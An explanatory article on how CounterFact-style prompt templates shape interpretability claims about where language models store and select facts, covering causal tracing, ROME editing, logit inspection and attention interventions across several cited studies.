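# How Prompt Templates in CounterFact-Style Datasets Shape Claims About Where Language Models Store and Select Facts

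## The CounterFact dataset and how researchers locate a fact inside a model

CounterFact is a dataset of 21,919 short English prompts about people, places, companies and products. Each prompt stops before its final word or name and comes with two endings, one true and one false. For "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", the true ending is "Ankara" and the false ending is "Glasgow". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the dataset in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to test model editing methods, which change one fact in a trained language model without retraining it.

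Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's output by the computations inside it, then used the same prompts to study where a model stores a fact and which components determine the answer when a stored fact and the text of the prompt disagree. A statement that particular layers, positions or attention heads are responsible for a behaviour is a localization claim. Many such claims rest on CounterFact sentences or datasets derived from them, and so inherit the peculiarities of those sentences. Each kind of fact has only a few templates, the answer is often a single token, and the subject always comes before the answer.

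### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT models split "Needle", for instance, into "Need" and "le". Given a prompt, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, that token is about 2.7 times as probable.

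The computation runs through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters and a favourite of interpretability studies, has 12 layers, and the larger Pythia-6.9B has 32. At every token position the model keeps a running vector, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small, and each layer adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. In symbols, with i for the position and l for the layer:

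x(i, l) = x(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

The term a is the output of the layer's attention block, and m is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. An attention block consists of several attention heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, then combines information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Researchers write L10H7 for head 7 in layer 10. An MLP block works on one position at a time. One matrix expands the vector, a nonlinear function transforms the result, and a second matrix compresses it again.

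Information moves from one token to another only through attention, and only forwards. The model predicts its answer from the last position of the prompt, so whatever it has computed about "Gazi University" at the position of "University" has to reach the final word, "in", through some attention head before it can affect the answer.

### How a record comes about

A CounterFact record starts as a fact triple made up of a subject, a relation and an object. In record 1067, these are Gazi University, "headquarters location" and Ankara. All three have entries in Wikidata, the public database of structured facts that accompanies Wikipedia. The relation's identifier there is P159, and Ankara's is Q3640.

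Meng and colleagues took their triples from ParaRel. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) had made this resource for a different purpose in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, to test whether a model gives the same answer when only the wording of a query changes. ParaRel combines templates with facts from T-REx, a large collection of triples aligned with Wikipedia abstracts. A template is a fixed sentence frame for one relation, with a slot for the subject. ParaRel has 328 templates for 38 relations, ranging from 2 to 20 per relation.

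Elazar and colleagues built the templates in four steps. They started with LAMA, an earlier fill-in-the-blank test with one template per relation. They then added templates from LPAQA, an automatically generated collection, keeping only those with the same meaning. Next they searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known fact, and extracted more templates from these by hand. The annotators wrote the rest themselves. Two other experts then corrected the list and dropped any template they could not agree on. Graduate students who checked a sample of the paraphrases agreed with the labels in 95.5% of cases, so the templates are generally good English paraphrases, though some are inelegant.

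To make the prompt for record 1067, the builders randomly drew the template "The headquarters of {} is in" from those for relation P159 and inserted the subject, Gazi University. They chose the false object, Glasgow, by a weighted draw over the objects that ParaRel lists for the same relation, so the false answer is of the same kind as the true one, in this case a city. Two more templates for the relation supplied the paraphrase prompts, "The headquarter of Gazi University is located in" and "Gazi University is headquartered in". For the neighbourhood prompts, the builders queried Wikidata for other subjects that share the true object, here organisations headquartered in Ankara, and sampled ten prompts about them, such as "Agricultural Bank is headquartered in". The record also includes generation prompts, such as "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by", for eliciting free text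 in which the fact should show indirectly.

Each part of the record tests for one way an edit can fail. Suppose someone edits a model to place Gazi University in Glasgow. The main prompt tests whether the edit worked at all, which means "Glasgow" should now be more probable than "Ankara". The paraphrase prompts test whether the change holds when the wording is different. The neighbourhood prompts test whether the edit left other facts unchanged, such as the location of the Agricultural Bank, for which "Ankara" should still be more probable. On their project page, Meng and colleagues describe the aim as distinguishing knowledge of a fact from mere repetition of a sentence. They also wanted the edits to be hard, and the false objects in CounterFact start with low scores compared with the true ones, whereas earlier benchmarks often asked for a new answer that the model already rated as likely.

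Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the paraphrase prompts also put unrelated text before the reworded sentence, on the idea that it should not change the answer. A low score on a paraphrase can therefore come from the rewording, the added text or both.

Templates belong to relations, not individual facts. The template in record 1067 fits any organisation with a headquarters, and the dataset reuses it accordingly. CounterFact has 20,391 different subjects but only 749 objects, and its average of 645 records per relation implies about 34 relations. If these relations have ParaRel's average of 8.63 templates each, roughly 300 templates produce all of the nearly 22,000 main prompts. An average over thousands of records therefore covers many subjects but few templates.

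This was acceptable for evaluating edits, because the paraphrase prompts were meant to expose an edit that worked with only one wording. Mechanistic studies have not always kept those prompts. A version of the data called counterfact-tracing keeps the prompt, subject, relation and two objects, but omits the paraphrase, neighbourhood and generation prompts. According to *Dataset Card for "counterfact-tracing"*, the original dataset was used for memory editing, and the reduced version is used in a study of how models recall facts.

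### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in the same paper as the dataset. The method damages the model's representation of the subject, repairs one internal state, and measures how much of the correct answer comes back. Hase and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", whose true object is "Seattle". The procedure needs three runs of the model:

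1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as it stands, and the researcher saves all the internal states. "Seattle" receives a probability of 0.923.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens, the vectors with which these tokens enter the first layer. The other words stay as they were. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the noise remains, but at one token position t and one layer l the researcher overwrites the damaged state with the saved clean state v(t, l). The later layers then compute as usual from this patched state.

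The tracing effect is the probability that this one restoration recovers:

Tracing effect = p(o | s_noise, r, v(t, l)) − p(o | s_noise, r)

Here o is the true object, s_noise is the noised subject and r is the relation. If restoring a state raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.401 (an invented figure), that state's tracing effect would be 0.400. Full recovery would give an effect of 0.922, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Hase and colleagues often divide the effect by this gap to make prompts comparable, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. The state in this example would then score about 0.43.

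Each restoration tests one position in one layer, so the researcher repeats it for every position and layer. For the nine tokens of the Space Needle prompt and the 28 layers of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, that takes 252 restorations. The resulting grid of scores is usually drawn as a heat map. Meng and colleagues averaged such grids over 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, completed correctly. These statements were built from CounterFact's facts and templates. The builders let the model continue a template and kept the text if the correct object appeared before any other capitalised word. The evidence for where facts are stored and the benchmark for editing them therefore share a set of sentences.

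One choice in this procedure is how many layers to restore at once. Restoring the output of a single MLP block tends to change very little, so researchers restore the MLP outputs of several adjacent layers together. The number of layers restored is the tracing window. With a window of three, the score for layer 10 describes the combined effect of restoring layers 9, 10 and 11. The Space Needle illustration uses a window of ten, and Hase and colleagues use five in their main experiments. A peak at a given layer therefore reflects a group of neighbouring layers, and a wider window produces a smoother curve.

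Researchers also choose how to corrupt the subject. Meng and colleagues add noise at three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, which is enough to destroy the prediction but also creates inputs that no real text would produce. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, avoid this by replacing the subject with another real one. For "Michael Jordan professionally played", whose answer is "basketball", they run the model on the same sentence about Pelé and then restore single states from the Jordan run, so all the states come from natural sentences. This changes the test slightly, because the restored state now has to override a specific competing answer, "soccer", which is absent when the subject is corrupted with noise.

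A large tracing effect means that the state at that point contains enough information to recover the answer in an otherwise damaged run. The score alone does not identify the weights that hold the fact, because the state is a product of everything that earlier layers have added to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues narrowed the possibilities by restoring the outputs of MLP blocks and attention blocks separately. They hypothesized that MLP blocks in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject at its last token and return stored properties of it, which attention later carries to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could hold any given fact. Because their hypothesis was about weights, they tested it by editing weights.

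### How ROME edits a fact

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, changes one matrix in one layer, the second matrix W of an MLP block. Meng and colleagues treat this matrix as a store of keys and values, with Wk ≈ v. The key k is the expanded vector inside the block at the last token of the subject, and the value v is what the block adds to the residual stream. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes the key for "Space Needle", averaged over several short random texts that precede the name. It then uses gradient descent to find a value v_new that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a". Last, it replaces W by W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v_new − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk). Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v_new. The edit is called "rank one" because the added term is a column vector times a row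 vector. The matrix C, which summarises keys from a large sample of Wikipedia text, limits the disturbance to other stored associations. The user must choose the layer in advance. For GPT-J the default is layer 6, a choice that Hase and colleagues attribute to averaged causal tracing results.

### Two answers in one prompt

Causal tracing follows one fact through a prompt that contains no competing answer. To study how a stored fact competes with a false statement in the prompt, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) made a new kind of prompt from CounterFact records in *Competition of Mechanisms*. Their Redefine prompts state a falsehood and then repeat the sentence up to the answer. The standard example is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Here "Apple" is the factual token, which the model can supply only from what it learned in training, and "Google" is the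 counterfactual token, which it can copy from the prompt. The method follows one logit for each answer, so Ortu and colleagues kept only records whose objects are single tokens. They report that they also kept only facts the model completes correctly without the false sentence, and drew 10,000 records from what remained.

They then used logit inspection, also known as the logit lens. At the end of an ordinary run, the model normalises the residual stream at the last position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary and so yields a logit for every token. Logit inspection applies the same step early:

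logits at position i, layer l = W_U · norm(x(i, l))

The researcher can track the logits for "Apple" and "Google" from layer to layer, at the last position or any other, without retraining or changing the model. The method assumes that intermediate layers already encode information in the same vocabulary format as the final layer. Ortu and colleagues concede that it can misjudge a token's importance, especially in early layers. A low logit for "Apple" in layer 2 is therefore weak evidence that the model has not yet retrieved anything about Apple.

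The residual stream is a sum, so the same projection also works on the separate contributions to it. Ortu and colleagues project the output of a single attention block, MLP block or attention head at the last position, and take the difference between the two logits:

Δcofa = logit of the counterfactual token − logit of the factual token

A positive Δcofa means that the component pushes the prediction towards "Google", and a negative one means that it pushes towards "Apple". One reason to measure a difference, given in *Dataset Card for "counterfact-tracing"*, is that it cancels the effect of components that only detect that a company name should come next and so raise both logits equally.

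The difference also doesn't show which of the two logits a head changed. A head that raises the logit of "Apple" by 1 and leaves "Google" unchanged has a Δcofa of −1, and so does a head that lowers "Google" by 1 and leaves "Apple" unchanged. The first head seems to supply the fact, while the second only suppresses a word that has already occurred in the prompt, a behaviour known as copy suppression, and might do the same in a sentence that contains no fact. Researchers have to look at the two logits separately to tell these heads apart.

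Logit inspection is observation only. To test whether a head matters to the outcome, Ortu and colleagues intervene with attention modification. They pick a head h in layer l and multiply a single one of its attention weights, the weight with which position i draws on an earlier position j, by a factor α:

A(i, j) ← α · A(i, j), with j < i

In the Redefine prompt, i is the last token and j is the position of "Google" in the first sentence. Setting α to 0 stops the head from attending to "Google" at that position, and setting it above 1 strengthens that attention. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated and extended the experiments in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. They call the operation "ablation" even at α = 5, although ablation ordinarily means removal and this setting amplifies the attention.

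The multiplication comes after the softmax that produces the attention weights, so the head's other weights stay the same and the total no longer adds up to 1. At α = 5, a weight of 0.4 becomes 2.0, more than the softmax maximum of 1. If the answer then changes from "Google" to "Apple", the researcher has shown that amplifying this weight can change the model's output. Testing whether the same head decides the answer at its normal strength requires a smaller α or switching the head off.

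## What the original experiments on fixed prompts reported

Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 statements for which GPT-2 XL had generated the correct object when it continued a template with its most probable next tokens. Each prompt consists of everything before the object, so it can include some of the model's output as well as the template. For example, if the model continued "Gazi University is headquartered in" with "the city of Ankara", the prompt would end with "the city of", which the model generated.

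On the intact prompts for these known facts, GPT-2 XL gave the correct token an average probability of only 27.0%. Adding noise to the subject, with ten different draws for each prompt, lowered the average to 8.47%. Full recovery would therefore mean a gain of about 18.6 percentage points, and each tracing effect below is a part of that gain.

### Where the tracing effects peaked

Two places stood out in the grid of layers and positions: the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt in the late layers. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, numbered from 0.

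| Restored part | Position | Layer | Average gain in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One whole state | Last subject token | 15 | 8.7 points |
| Ten adjacent MLP outputs | Last subject token | Centred on 17 | 6.6 points |
| Ten adjacent attention outputs | Last subject token | Any | at most 1.6 points |
| Ten adjacent attention outputs | Last token of the prompt | Centred on 32 | About 8 points |

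Restoring a single state at the end of the subject's name thus recovered almost half of the probability lost to the noise. An appendix to the paper gives a lower figure for this peak, a rise of about 6.5 points to 15.0%. When the researchers picked the best layer separately for each prompt, restoring a state at the last subject token raised the probability to 19.5% on average, so the prompts did not all peak in the same layer.

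The late site was expected, because the model computes its prediction from the final-layer state at the last position. Restoring that state necessarily restores the whole prediction. Meng and colleagues presented the early site as the discovery, because at that point the model has not yet processed the rest of the sentence. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", the state at "le" cannot contain information about the words "is in the city of".

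The difference between 6.6 and 1.6 points suggested that MLP blocks account for most of the effect at the early site. To test this, the researchers again restored a clean state at the last subject token, but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values so that the restored state could not act through them. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. Freezing the attention blocks in the same way produced no such transition. Low-layer states apparently affect the output only after the middle MLP blocks process them, and higher-layer states already include the results of that processing.

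From these results, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that middle MLP blocks store facts. To test this, they applied ROME at every combination of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and they carried over to reworded prompts most reliably around layer 18, close to the tracing peaks.

The edits worked well by the standards of the time. On 7,500 CounterFact records, GPT-2 XL after a ROME edit preferred the new, false object to the old one in 100% of cases on the main prompt, up from 22.2% before editing, and in 96.4% on the paraphrases. It gave the right answer on 75.4% of the neighbourhood prompts, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% on the main prompt, but its neighbourhood score fell to 40.4%.

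A successful edit to a middle MLP block shows that the block can determine the answer, but not that the fact was stored there before the edit. Hase and colleagues later checked whether a fact's tracing scores predict where editing it will succeed.

The pattern recurred in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), although the peak layers differed. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention also mattered more at the early site. Individual prompts could depart from the pattern. In a prompt about who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows". In one about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the word "Electric" hardly mattered. Averaging over 1,000 prompts hides such cases, where part of a name is enough to suggest the answer.

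### How noise and joint restoration change the peak

Meng and colleagues tried several kinds of corruption: noise drawn from a uniform distribution, noise matched to the observed distribution of the embeddings, and noise extended to the token after the subject. The early site appeared each time. But all these variants give the model random vectors that did not occur in its training.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared corrupting the subject with noise to replacing it with another real subject. (Activation patching is the general name for methods, including causal tracing, that copy an internal state from one run into another.) They assembled 145 pairs of prompts from CounterFact and from the set of known facts. The two prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens but different answers, as in "Wii MotionPlus is developed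 by" (Nintendo) and "Chromebook Pixel is developed by" (Google). They used each prompt once as the clean version and once as the corrupted one, and restored MLP outputs at the last subject token, again in GPT-2 XL.

When Zhang and Nanda restored five layers together, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, while replacement produced one that was hardly visible. Across the window sizes they tried, the peak under noise was two to five times as high as under replacement. The competing answer that a replacement introduces might explain part of this gap. Zhang and Nanda also suspect that noise contributes to the gap by disrupting the model's ordinary workings in addition to removing information about the subject.

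Zhang and Nanda's evidence for this comes from a different task in GPT-2 small, where the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". A few attention heads, called name movers, attend from the last word to "Mary" and copy the name. On 500 intact prompts, they gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. When the researchers changed the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, the name movers showed the same pattern with the two names exchanged. When the researchers instead added noise to the second "John", the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it concerns names in a story, not stored facts.

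Restoring neighbouring MLP layers together also raises the peak. Zhang and Nanda restored the layers one at a time, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sum with the effect of restoring the same layers together. They used Gaussian noise and measured probability, as Meng and colleagues had done. The joint peak was 1.40 times the summed peak for a window of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. When restored one at a time, the middle layers showed only a weak peak, at layer 15.

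The excess may arise because restoring several layers at once keeps corrupted information from re-entering between them. The layers may also do something together that none of them does alone.

The choice of measure matters too, and here it bears on the position of the peak. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the sum at the middle tokens of the subject:

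| Corruption | Ratio measured in probability | Ratio measured in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement of the subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A ratio above 1 favours the last subject token over the middle tokens. The ratio is above 1 for three of the four combinations, but below 1 for noise with logit differences.

Zhang and Nanda do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory or inflated, and noise does not always sharpen a peak. When GPT-J added and subtracted numbers, replacement gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did. Their comparison weakens the claim that a fact resides in a narrow band of layers. It does less to weaken the broader claim that MLP blocks at the subject contribute to recall over a range of early and middle layers. A shallow peak fits the hypothesis of Meng and colleagues that information accumulates over many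 middle layers, any of which could hold a given fact, but it is a poor guide for picking one layer out of 48.

### From the subject's name to the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) cut connections inside the model instead of adding noise to the subject. They also used CounterFact, with 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J, all of which the respective model completed correctly. They looked for connections the model needs to produce the answer, whereas causal tracing is used to find states that are sufficient to restore it.

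Geva and colleagues' first method, attention knockout, stops one position from attending to another. It sets the attention score between the two to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes that attention weight 0 and increases the others. They applied it to all heads in a run of adjacent layers, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. For example, they could stop the final "by" in "Beats Music is owned by" from attending to "Beats Music" in layers 26 to 34, and measure how the probability of "Apple" changed.

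Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45% in earlier layers. Information about the relation apparently reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

The order of words in the template could have produced this sequence, so the researchers separated prompts that begin with the subject from prompts in which it comes later. Subject information reached the last position in the same range of layers in both groups, but the size of the effects depended on the template. When the relation words came first, blocking them did more damage across more layers. Geva and colleagues attribute this to GPT models' heavy dependence on the first position of a text, regardless of which word is there. When they left the first position unblocked, the largest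 drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%.

To find out what the last subject token contains by the time the model reads from it, Geva and colleagues projected its state onto the vocabulary and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". To score the lists automatically, they collected Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject and counted how many of the 50 tokens occurred in them. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, much higher than at other positions. They call this process subject enrichment.

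The enrichment depends mainly on early MLP blocks. When the researchers set the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP blocks to zero at the last subject token, the share of related words in the upper layers fell by about 88% on average. Doing the same to attention blocks lowered it by less than 30%. These results match Meng and colleagues' findings on the token position and the importance of MLP blocks, but they place much of the processing in lower layers than Meng and colleagues had emphasised.

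An enriched subject representation still contains dozens of candidate answers, and the model has to select one. Geva and colleagues projected what each attention block added at the last position onto the vocabulary and checked whether the top token was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, it was in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks. In GPT-J, the figures were 76.7% and 41%. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the attention figure for GPT-2 XL to 30.2%. The eventual answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the state the attention blocks read from and first in what they wrote, so the blocks don't simply pass on the subject's top-scoring word.

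For 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the researchers found an attention head whose weights link a token of the subject to the answer, such as "iPod" to "Apple". In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads. Some of the factual association therefore seems to be stored in attention weights, whereas Meng and colleagues hypothesized that attention moves information. The two accounts are compatible if MLP blocks supply much of the information about a subject and attention heads select from it, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that one block holds the fact.

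This method can miss information that leaves the subject's position before the blocked layers begin, so Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at once. Zeroing ten blocks also puts the model in a state that no text would produce, and Zhang and Nanda extend their concern about noise to this kind of ablation.

### Overriding a memorised capital city

Unlike the prompts described so far, those in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) include a false answer that competes with the true one. For example, a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London, then asks what the capital of Poland is. "London" is the in-context answer and "Warsaw" is the memorised one. The researchers combined about 250 countries with one another's capitals to produce 62,992 prompts from a single template. They let the model write a full sentence and recorded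 which city appeared in it.

The outcome depended on how common the names were in the training data. Yu and colleagues counted countries and cities in the Pile, the collection of 210 million documents used to train the Pythia models. The more often a country appeared there, the more often the model gave the memorised capital. A well-known false answer, such as Beijing, displaced the true capital less often than an obscure one, such as Palikir. Larger models also gave the memorised capital more often, up to the largest in the study, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

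To find the components involved, the researchers projected the output of every attention head onto the two city names and took the difference, much as Δcofa does. They used 200 prompts for this search, 100 for each outcome. In Pythia-1.4b, which has 384 heads, they chose head 15.7 (layer 15, head 7) as the "memory head" because it consistently favoured the true capital, and they chose an "in-context head" that favoured the false one. They then multiplied the chosen head's value vectors, the content it passes on, by a factor α.

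The strongest result came from setting α = −0.7 on the memory head. Pythia-1.4b then gave the in-context city in 86.2% of all prompts, up from 26% (the paper's abstract and introduction give 88% instead of 86.2%), and the memorised city in 4%, down from 43%. The influence of word frequency also disappeared. A negative α reverses a head's contribution rather than just removing it, so a head that had raised the score of "Warsaw" now lowers it.

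The opposite change was much harder to produce. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of memorised answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that attention heads alone cannot recover the stored fact because MLP blocks supply part of it.

The researchers also examined which words the memory head promotes by breaking its weight matrix into its main directions and reading each as a list of words. Many of the words were geographical, which suggests that the head handles places rather than truth in general. A trial on CounterFact, whose prompts cover many kinds of fact, supported this interpretation. One prompt was "Apple A5 is developed by Google. Apple A5 is created by". With the same heads and values of α, the model gave fewer memorised answers, fewer in-context answers, and more answers that were neither. The researchers did not search for new heads on these prompts,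 so heads with the same function may exist for other subjects.

### "Apple" against "Google" in GPT-2 small

Ortu and colleagues started from CounterFact, so their data included many relations from the beginning. They report that 219,180 samples passed their filters, about ten times the number of records in CounterFact, and do not explain the difference. They drew their 10,000 Redefine prompts at random from these samples.

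In 96% of these prompts, GPT-2 small gave the counterfactual token ("Google" in the iPhone example) a higher probability than the factual one, and Pythia-6.9B did so in about 70%.

Logit inspection showed that the factual token scored highest at the subject in the early layers. The first MLP block raised its average logit at the subject in the second sentence from 0.9 to 1.93, which is consistent with the early enrichment that Geva and colleagues had described. The counterfactual token scored highest at its own position in the first sentence, as expected, since the word appears there. At the last position, both logits rose from below 1 to around 15 in the final layer, and a clear gap appeared between them after the fifth layer.

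Attention blocks widened this gap more than MLP blocks did, and a few heads accounted for most of the attention blocks' contribution. L7H2 and L7H10 together supplied 75% of the positive Δcofa in layer 7, and L9H6 and L9H9 supplied 65% in layer 9. L10H0 and L10H10 also pushed strongly towards the counterfactual token.

Only two heads pushed strongly the other way. L10H7 accounted for 33% of the negative Δcofa in the whole network and L11H10 for 37%, or 70% together. From the last position, both heads attend mainly to "Google", the same token that the copying heads attend to, which suggests that they don't fetch "Apple" from the subject. The label "factual" fits them only on the basis of their Δcofa.

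Heads L10H7 and L11H10 help "Apple" by making "Google" less likely. They contribute −1.13 and −1.05, respectively, to the logit of the counterfactual token, the lowest values of any head in the model. Neither head boosts the factual token, whose logit in each is below the average for that head's layer. Ortu and colleagues suggest that suppressing the wrong answer may be easier for a model to learn than raising the right one.

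Earlier work on other prompts had already identified the same two heads. Ortu and colleagues cite *Copy Suppression* (McDougall and colleagues, 2023), a detailed study of one attention head, for the finding that L10H7 and L11H10 suppress copying in GPT-2 small. In Zhang and Nanda's account of the work on the John and Mary task, both heads are "negative name movers", which lower the score of the correct name while the name movers raise it, and so make the model worse at the task. That task involves no stored fact. This is strong evidence that the heads respond to a word the model is about to repeat, whether or not the word is true. In a Redefine prompt the repeated word is always false, so suppressing it always favours the true answer.

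When Ortu and colleagues disabled both heads, the share of prompts in which the factual token came out ahead fell from 4.13% to 0.65%, or from about 413 prompts to 65 in a set of 10,000. At their normal strength, the heads account for most of these few cases, but disabling them left the outcome of the great majority of prompts unchanged.

Amplification had a much larger effect. Ortu and colleagues multiplied the attention weight from the last token to the counterfactual token in these two heads, trying factors of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and kept 5 because it gave the most factual answers. This changed 2 of the 33,264 attention weights that GPT-2 small computes for a prompt, and the share of factual answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B they changed one weight in each of three heads, L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8, and the share rose from 30% to 50%.

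More attention to a false word can favour the true one when a head suppresses the word it attends to. A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so five times the weight on "Google" means five times as much of whatever the head writes in response to it. If L10H7's entire contribution of −1.13 came from that position, it would become −5.65. This would not require the model to recall more about Apple. If Ortu and colleagues counted factual wins here as they did for the 96%, by comparing only the two tokens, "Apple" could win even if the model's actual prediction were a third word.

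They also sorted the prompts by how similar the two answers are, using a separate model of word meaning. Factual answers became more common as similarity increased. For the most similar pairs, Pythia-6.9B ranked the factual token higher in almost 45% of cases.

Ortu and colleagues thus greatly increased the number of answers that came from memory, which Yu and colleagues had found difficult. Ortu and colleagues attributed the difference to their wider range of topics, the different framing of the prompts, or their more narrowly aimed intervention. The results already differed widely before any intervention. Pythia-1.4b adopted the false capital in 26% of Yu and colleagues' prompts, while Pythia-6.9B preferred the false token in about 70% of Ortu and colleagues' prompts, even though Yu and colleagues had found that larger models rely more on memory. Some of this gap may come from how the two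 studies count answers, but their prompts also differ. A Redefine prompt announces a redefinition and then repeats its own sentence word for word, whereas the capital-city prompt asks a question.

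## What the form of the prompt decides before any measurement

The Redefine prompt and the capital-city question are worded differently, and a prompt's wording limits what any measurement on it can reveal. Some of these limits follow from how a GPT model processes text, so they hold regardless of what the model has learned. Others are conjectures about what a model is likely to do with a given prompt, and they need to be tested with data.

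### The state at the end of a name

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) builds a dataset from ParaRel templates that includes the prompts "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" and "Thomas Ong was born in". A GPT model attends only backwards, so the state x(i, l) depends only on the first i tokens. Because the two prompts share every token up to and including "Ong", the state at "Ong" is identical in every layer, and the MLP blocks there add the same vectors whether the sentence is about citizenship or birthplace.

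Suppose causal tracing gives a peak at "Ong" for the citizenship prompt. The peak shows that the state there contains something the answer depends on, but it cannot by itself show that an MLP block looked up Ong's citizenship. With the same noise, tracing the birthplace prompt would restore the same clean vector among the same damaged ones. If the two scores differed, the difference would have to come from how later positions use that vector or from which answer is scored. This deduction leaves open what the vector contains, which could be many facts about Ong or little more than a code for his name.

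Rewording the prompt doesn't help as long as the subject stays in front. "Thomas Ong holds a citizenship of" leaves the state at "Ong" exactly as it was, so agreement between such paraphrases tests only the later positions. Saynova and colleagues chose templates that begin with the subject because this simplifies the causal reasoning, and they list the choice among their limitations. (Three of their ten templates for a person's field of work, such as "The expertise of [X] is", begin with the relation anyway.)

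Left-to-right processing also explains a limit on editing that Meng and colleagues report. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so altering both takes two edits. ROME attaches the new information to the key at the last token of "Space Needle". In the reversed sentence, the model has to produce that name before it can compute the key, because the name is not in the prompt.

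Relation-first wording removes the restriction. In "The official language of Australia is", the state at "Australia" can draw on "official language", so it may differ from the state at "Australia" in "The capital of Australia is". The model could then look up the particular relation at the subject. That it does so is a conjecture, and a peak at "Australia" doesn't confirm it, since a general lookup of facts about Australia could produce the same peak. CounterFact mixes both orders, so a tracing map averaged over its prompts combines prompts that allow a relation-specific lookup at the subject with prompts that don't.

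There is some evidence that models use earlier context in this way. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examines prompts about facts that change over the years, with a phrase that specifies the time. Stopping the subject's tokens from attending to this phrase damaged the prediction, so the state at the subject held information beyond the name. The last position also attended directly to the phrase in later layers. These results concern dates, though, and a relation might behave differently.

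*Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) varies the order of subject and relation. With its main template, "Given [subject], the [relation] of this one is", the effects at the last position fall into three stages, and the relation acts before the subject. Two other templates, including "Tell me that the [relation] of [subject] is", put the relation first. With these, the relation's effect still comes earlier, but the stages are less distinct and the gap is smaller. At least part of the clear separation in the main experiment therefore comes from the template.

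### Why the last token of the name

The last token of a name is the first position where the model can combine all the name's parts. In "Thomas Ong", the state at "Thomas" contains nothing about "Ong", so information that requires the full name can appear only at "Ong" or later. The architecture makes the last subject token a likely place for a peak, but it doesn't guarantee one, because later positions could read the parts of the name separately.

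In GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position of the prompt to all but one subject token. When the last subject token was blocked, the probability of the answer typically fell by 50% to 100%. When it was the only subject token left unblocked, the model usually still made the same prediction, so it seems to collect what it needs from that token.

Some of this collecting may have little to do with stored facts. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), the successor to the ROME paper, reports a strong effect of the earliest attention layers at the last subject token in GPT-J. It attributes this to the model recognising several tokens as one name. Something similar could explain part of any effect at this position, since noise damages the name along with everything that depends on it.

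One-token names are a useful comparison because the model doesn't have to combine tokens to form them. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) applied causal tracing to 100 sentences with such subjects and found a larger effect at the word right after the subject in every model tested. The paper suggests that a single position has too little room for knowledge to accumulate, so the model continues accumulating it at the next word. If so, the usual peak partly reflects the length of the names. Another possible cause is that GPT models depend heavily on the first position, which a one-token subject occupies when it starts the prompt.

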